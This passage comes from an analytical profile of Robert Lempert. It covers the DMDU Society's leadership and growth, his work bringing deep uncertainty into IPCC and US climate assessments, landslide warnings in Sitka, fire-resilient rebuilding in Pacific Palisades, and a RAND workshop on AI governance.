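In 2018 Lempert ran for what he said would be a final term. He wanted to expand training, find steadier funding and set benchmarks to measure the society's progress. He had no opponent on the preliminary list of candidates. Members cast 105 ballots and elected him for 2019 and 2020, according to the DMDU Society (2018). The society was still small, and the number of ballots was about the same as the number of people who had come to Delft three years earlier.

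The society also depended heavily on RAND. Lempert, Popper and the administrator, Andrea Golay, were three of its eight officers and all worked at RAND, and Dewar chaired the election committee. The rules limited RAND's influence somewhat by barring the president and vice president from coming from the same institution. Lempert stepped down at the start of 2021, after five years as president, and Kwakkel was the only candidate listed to succeed him.

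The DMDU Society had set goals for 2023 that included "sufficient and stable sources of funding" and becoming a "vector of contagion" into other professional groups. In 2020, Popper wrote that the society had never managed to fill the post of fundraiser, and that its lack of money was limiting what it could do for members and the public. He offered to take the job himself.

It is hard to say how far the methods had spread by then. When Johnson arrived at Purdue, he found that many of his new colleagues were interested in deep uncertainty but none had allowed for it in their own research. Rozenberg wrote in 2018 that some people wanted to follow the existing guidelines but were "afraid of their complexity" or didn't know which method to choose. She had proposed a simple checklist for institutions such as the World Bank and led the committee that worked on it. Johnson and Rozenberg were both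 running for office in the society and had reason to stress how much work remained, but their accounts fit what the participants in Delft had said.

The Bureau of Reclamation is a more encouraging case. RAND analysts helped it with the Colorado River study in 2012. According to the DMDU Society's *People*, Nathan Bonham, a civil engineer at the Bureau, now uses DMDU methods to help plan how it runs the river's reservoirs. He learned them at the University of Colorado, where he wrote his dissertation on ways to judge how robust environmental policies are. The Bureau once relied on outside analysts but now has at least some of the expertise on its own staff, which is better evidence of lasting adoption than a single commissioned study.

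### The society now

In August 2026, Edmundo Molina-Perez of Tecnológico de Monterrey, a Mexican university, was president and Rozenberg was vice president. RAND, which used to supply the president, was still prominent, with two of the other six officers. Popper, who now teaches mainly in Monterrey, was in charge of the rules. The other three officers came from Penn State, the Bureau of Reclamation and an investment group in Kenya.

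The society met in London in 2025 and scheduled its thirteenth annual conference for November 2026 in Baton Rouge, Louisiana. The program in the DMDU Society's *2026 annual meeting* ranged from coastal flooding and energy to democracy, armed conflict and artificial intelligence. The society also planned an award for work that had influenced a policy or institutional decision, which at least encourages members to document such cases.

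The DMDU Society has also begun to run week-long summer schools, at Utrecht University in 2025 and at Churchill College, Cambridge, in August 2026. For the Cambridge school, the society (2026) listed Lempert as the teacher of "Foundations of DMDU" and Popper as the teacher of a course on public policy and group decisions. Yakov Ben-Haim was to teach info-gap decision theory, a method for assessing how wrong a best estimate could be before a plan stops being good enough. Henry Graumlich of Calleguas, a California water district, was to teach a course on working with policymakers. The organizers aimed for 40 students.

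## Climate assessments and his case for a different kind of expert advice

### Writing for the IPCC

Lempert has also brought the concept of deep uncertainty into official reports that summarize climate research for governments. The most influential of these come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988. Every five to seven years, volunteer scientists review the published research in three volumes. Working Group I covers the physical climate, Working Group II the damage and how to adapt to it, and Working Group III ways of cutting emissions. The panel's 195 member governments then approve a short summary of each volume line by line.

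Lempert had contributed to the IPCC by 2007, though his biographies don't say what he wrote. He was later a lead author of the chapter on decision making in Working Group II's 2014 volume, and a coordinating lead author of chapter 1 of its 2022 volume (Reynolds and Irvine, 2022, introducing their podcast interview *Robert Lempert on climate impacts in the IPCC and deep uncertainty*). Coordinating lead authors are jointly responsible for a whole chapter. They divide the writing among the lead authors, bring in specialists for particular passages, make sure the team answers reviewers' comments, and keep the chapter consistent with the others.

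Chapter 1 set out the concepts for the rest of the volume. The IPCC had previously described risk in terms of the hazard, who and what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are. Among other changes, the chapter added people's responses to this account. A sea wall, for example, reduces flooding but may also attract new housing that then needs permanent protection.

Some publications call Lempert a Nobel laureate, including Zócalo Public Square's *Nobel Peace Prize Winner Robert Lempert* and Mussio's *New Report* (2025), which announces a project that Mussio and Lempert worked on together. The 2007 Peace Prize went to Al Gore and to the IPCC as a body, so individual IPCC contributors are not laureates. Lempert doesn't seem to claim otherwise. When Zócalo asked where he kept his prize, he replied that he had "a nice little letter" of thanks from the IPCC, which he had stuck on his office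 door.

He has done similar work in the United States. RAND lists him as a chapter lead for the Fourth National Climate Assessment, the federal government's 2018 report on how climate change affects the country. His chapter was on adaptation. He also chaired the peer review panel for California's fourth climate assessment and sat on several study panels of the National Academies.

### How deep uncertainty entered the reports

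*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence, Kopp and colleagues, 2024) searches all six rounds of IPCC reports for the term itself, the field's methods and similar ideas. It gives no rule for deciding which ideas count as similar, and most of the seven authors had helped write the reports, so the paper is closer to a history by insiders than to an audit.

The first report, in 1990, expressed confidence that research would reduce the uncertainties. The second, in 1995, tried to compare the cost of climate damage with the cost of preventing it. Its economists could not agree on how much weight to give future damage, and a bitter dispute arose over what dollar value to put on a life in rich and poor countries. Governments and authors concluded that nobody could yet do such a calculation objectively for the whole world.

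The Third Assessment of 2001 was the first to discuss RDM. Its volume on emissions also replaced the search for the best course over the next hundred years with the question "what is the best course for the near term", given uncertainty about the long term. The team that wrote its emissions scenarios refused, despite pressure, to say which was most likely. They thought such odds would mislead, partly because people may change their behavior in response to the scenarios.

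Progress was uneven after that. The guidance for the 2007 report mentioned decisions that hold up over a wide range of futures but did not suggest how to find them. The 2014 report introduced Haasnoot's adaptation pathways and included many more findings that mattered to planners but in which scientists had low confidence. Its volume on emissions contained probably the longest discussion of decision theory in any of the reports, but Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues judged that it offered no clear conclusions for policy. The IPCC finally added deep uncertainty to its glossary in the sixth round, which finished in 2023.

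Sea level is the best example of what changed. For very high emissions, the sixth report projected a likely rise of about 0.6 to 1 meter by 2100. This range left out some processes that might make the ice sheets collapse quickly, because scientists disagree about how those processes work. Earlier reports might have confined them to a footnote, but the sixth put them beside the main projection and warned that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 meters. The IPCC uses "low confidence" for a finding that is the best available statement but that new evidence could easily change, not for one that is probably false.

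The report also presented the projections as a range of dates at which the sea might reach a given height. Suppose the town from the earlier example knows that its low wall will fail after 1 meter of rise and that a higher one takes fifteen years to build. The town can use the range of dates for the first meter to work out how soon it might have to start building, while a forecast of the sea level in 2100 is of limited use to it.

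The physical scientists arranged their results to suit people designing adaptive strategies, which is good evidence that the field's ideas affected the reports. The evidence from the earlier rounds is weaker, because analysts who had never heard of DMDU also refused to assign probabilities to scenarios.

A related problem affects the sixth report's assessment of the methods themselves. One of its special sections concludes, with "high confidence", that deep uncertainty methods are helping people make timely decisions that avoid foreseeable harm. Lempert, Haasnoot and Lawrence helped write that section. This was not improper, since the IPCC chooses authors for their expertise and outside reviewers read the drafts. But it meant that people who had developed or promoted the methods helped assess them. Only two years earlier, Mogensen and Thorstad had judged the methods too new to have a track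 record.

The IPCC did not adopt everything, either. Working Groups I and II relied mainly on five standard scenarios, which they chose at the start instead of deriving them from many model runs. Working Group III had more than 1,200 scenarios, which seems an ideal case for scenario discovery, but its authors used expert judgment to pick a few illustrative ones.

### Advice for the seventh report

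For the seventh round, Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues mainly propose changing the order of work. The three groups now plan and largely write their volumes before anyone drafts the Synthesis Report, which combines them for policymakers. Lempert and his colleagues compare this to predict-then-act, because the science comes first and the decisions it should inform come last. They suggest that the IPCC first sketch the Synthesis Report with policymakers and then plan the volumes to answer the questions in it.

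They would also give authors a new guidance note. The existing guidance covers how to describe what scientists know, and the new note would separately explain, with examples, which kinds of plan suit which kinds of ignorance. Working Group III could look for the plans with the least risk instead of the least cost, an approach Lempert had proposed with Ajay Gambhir in 2023. Authors should also say plainly when delay has made an option impossible. For instance, it may no longer be possible to limit warming to 1.5°C without exceeding it for a time.

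The hardest problem is scale, because most studies using these methods concern a single river, city or coast, while the IPCC reports on the whole world. The seven suggest that Working Group II define about a dozen typical situations, stress-test common adaptation measures in each, and report when each measure begins to fail. This could be very useful to a small town with no analysts of its own, but it could also mislead a town whose situation only appears to match one of the typical ones.

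Involving policymakers earlier is risky because it would give governments, which already negotiate the wording of the summaries, more influence over which questions the scientists ask. The seven want the IPCC to remain "policy-relevant, not policy-prescriptive", but they don't explain how it would resist a government that wanted an awkward question left out. The proposal still seems worth trying, because an accurate report can still answer questions that no decision depends on.

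### Experts in a time of upheaval

Lempert makes a broader version of this case in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), a RAND paper, and in *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (2025), an essay for Zócalo. The "Great Acceleration" is the surge since about 1950 in human activity and its effects on the planet. He says it has brought great gains in wealth, freedom and well-being, but also environmental damage, huge inequalities and disruptive technologies. He concludes that some kind of transformation is now inevitable, for good or bad.

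Lempert distrusts predictions but makes this one confidently, and the 2024 paper gives a reason for it, at least for climate change. Either countries will transform their economies to cut emissions fast enough to meet their goals, or the climate will transform the places where people live. Transformation follows in both cases, so the prediction doesn't depend on knowing which will happen.

Lempert thinks this puts experts in a paradoxical position. People need them more than ever, because unaided intuition is a poor guide to conditions nobody has experienced. Yet the same changes will surprise the experts too. If they claim to know what will happen, people will trust them less after each surprise. The usual methods make this worse by rewarding advisers who sound more certain than their evidence allows.

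Lempert proposes that experts work with the public and decision-makers to find policies that would turn out well whatever happens. They would use several models instead of one and expect to revise the plan as they learned. He hopes this would repair what he calls "fractured conversations" about policy, since people can agree on a plan without agreeing on a forecast.

Lempert's diagnosis is more convincing than his promise. "No matter what the future brings" is too strong, since every adaptive strategy in the Colorado River study failed in the driest futures. It is also unclear whether people would trust an expert who declined to predict. RAND's combat modelers did not satisfy their critics when they declined to forecast the Falklands war. An adviser who can tell a water agency that its plan fails if rainfall drops by a tenth is in a better position, because the agency can act on that. But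 experiments would be needed to show whether such advice builds more trust than a forecast, and Lempert's argument rests mostly on reasoning and case histories.

### When a forecast is worth having

In *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, the slides for a 2021 talk, Lempert calls prediction "a core principle of the scientific method" but objects to relying on it for policy when uncertainty is deep or people disagree. He goes further in his 2025 book chapter, saying that on problems such as climate change the quest for predictions can be "counterproductive and sometimes dangerous".

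In the 2024 paper, Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues treat human-caused warming as virtually certain. They also concede that scientists can project the average global temperature far more accurately than extreme rain in one river basin, and that analysts can estimate the costs of established technologies far better than those of new ones. They generally favor predict-then-act where good probabilities exist, as the 2006 paper on RDM did.

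Even a stated probability may be too vague for the decision. The IPCC calls an event "extremely unlikely" if its chance is between 0 and 5 percent. Suppose a flood would do $100 million of damage and a defense that prevents all of it costs $3 million a year. If the yearly chance of the flood is 1 percent, the expected loss is $1 million a year and the defense isn't worth its price. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is $5 million a year and the defense is worth buying. The decision changes at 3 percent, and "extremely unlikely" includes chances both above and below that.

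A rough forecast can also be good enough when a mistake is easy to correct. The paper gives the example of an engineer who knows that storms in a region probably won't change much but has no new probabilities for them. If the design doesn't commit anyone for decades, the engineer can reasonably use whatever figures are available.

The paper also distinguishes uncertainty that research could reduce in time from uncertainty it could not. If three more years of river measurements would settle whether the flood's chance is above 3 percent, and the defense can wait, measuring may be a better choice than an elaborate stress test. If the measurements would take forty years, the planners need a strategy that works without them. These concessions make his position much more moderate than some of his titles suggest. In practice, the parties may still disagree about whether a forecast is good enough,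 and they would also have to settle that before choosing a method.

### Landslide warnings in Sitka

Lempert's work in Sitka, Alaska, shows how a forecast can be part of the advice he favors. In August 2015, heavy rain set off landslides there that killed three people. He and six co-authors, including Lisa Busch of the Sitka Sound Science Center, described the response in a 2023 article on "participatory co-design", in which residents help design the warning system. The project led to a public website that shows the current landslide risk, based largely on measured and forecast rainfall.

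A warning system is no use without some prediction. But a prediction doesn't settle when people should leave home, because that depends on what leaving costs them. A simple rule is to leave when

chance of a slide > cost of leaving ÷ harm avoided by leaving

Suppose being caught in a landslide does 500 units of harm. For a couple who can stay with friends, leaving does 1 unit of harm, so they should go when the chance of a slide passes 0.2 percent. For a family with a bedridden grandparent, leaving does 5 units, so the threshold is 1 percent. An official who picks a single alarm level will warn one household too late or the other too often, and people who get too many alarms may begin to ignore them. Geologists can estimate the chance of a slide, but they have to ask residents how harmful a slide or an evacuation would be for them.

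Lempert and colleagues call this combination of expert analysis and discussion with the people affected "deliberation with analysis", following the US National Research Council. Sitka is a good place to try it because the town has fewer than 10,000 people, all of them have seen the danger they face, and few gain anything by denying it. A national carbon policy has none of these advantages. Deadly slides in Sitka are rare, so it may take many years to learn how well the warnings work.

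### Rebuilding Pacific Palisades

In CalMatters' *A Climate Scientist's Brush with Wildfire* (2019), Lempert describes how a neighbor pounded on his door in the middle of the night as the Getty fire spread near Pacific Palisades, his Los Angeles neighborhood. Officials had ordered much of the area to evacuate, but he hadn't received the message.

In January 2025 another fire destroyed his house. He has since been meeting with neighbors in a former dry cleaner's to imagine a fire-resilient Palisades in 2035, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Researcher's goal* (Haggerty, 2025). He hopes to turn their ideas into computer simulations that could guide the rebuilding. He told the newspaper that one can "spin out all sorts of disaster scenarios" for 2035, and that ignoring them while rebuilding makes them much more likely.

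In an article on wildfire for the *Palisadian-Post*, a local newspaper, he argued for large changes by comparing people's views to elastic and plastic materials. An elastic material springs back to its old shape after a shock, while a plastic one stays deformed. RAND quotes him as saying that people with an elastic view expect things to "snap back", while those with a plastic view accept that the world "has fundamentally changed" and that their only choice is whether to shape it.

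This is a harder test than Sitka. Houses last for decades, so mistakes in rebuilding are expensive to correct, and each owner's safety depends partly on what the neighbors build. Many residents also, understandably, want their old street back as soon as possible after a fire. A stress test could show them which combinations of wind, building materials and blocked roads would destroy the new neighborhood too, but it could not make them pay for the remedy. In spring 2026 the podcast Rebuilding L.A. said there was still no solid plan for carrying out or financing the many proposals for safer neighborhoods.

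Others at RAND see a different main obstacle. In RAND's *L.A. Fires Anniversary* (2026), Patrick Roberts argues that sensors, drones and fire-resistant materials could already prevent many disasters, but aren't widely used because agencies, insurers and companies work under different rules and budgets. He wants a federal hub to coordinate them. The two approaches are compatible, but if Roberts is right, even an excellent local plan will depend on institutions that the neighbors don't control.

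Lempert is both an expert and a property owner here, which gives him local knowledge and a personal stake in the outcome. People with time to attend workshops may also differ from those who have moved away or are still fighting with their insurers. If the simulations use only the attendees' goals, they could make a narrow set of preferences look like the whole community's.

### Artificial intelligence

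AI is a small part of Lempert's work. In June 2024 RAND and the Long Run Institute, a group that applies history to current decisions, held a workshop in Washington on how to govern AI. Mussio, who chairs the institute, names Lempert as one of four people behind the project. According to the proceedings, RAND (2025), the workshop used "backcasting", in which people imagine living in a future they want and then describe how the world got there. The organizers worried that AI might change society too much for anyone to imagine the result, so they added a close study of history. The workshop covered how governments might prepare for AI, rather than alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

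Unlike RDM, backcasting doesn't need a computer model. That may be an advantage with AI, because there is little past experience on which to base a model of how AI will change a whole society.

Lempert also taught a session on how and why to imagine future worlds, for a course run by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes powerful new technologies. According to the institute's *Robert Lempert, RAND*, students on the course designed a world for 2045 and considered climate change, the risks of AI and the ethics of new technologies.
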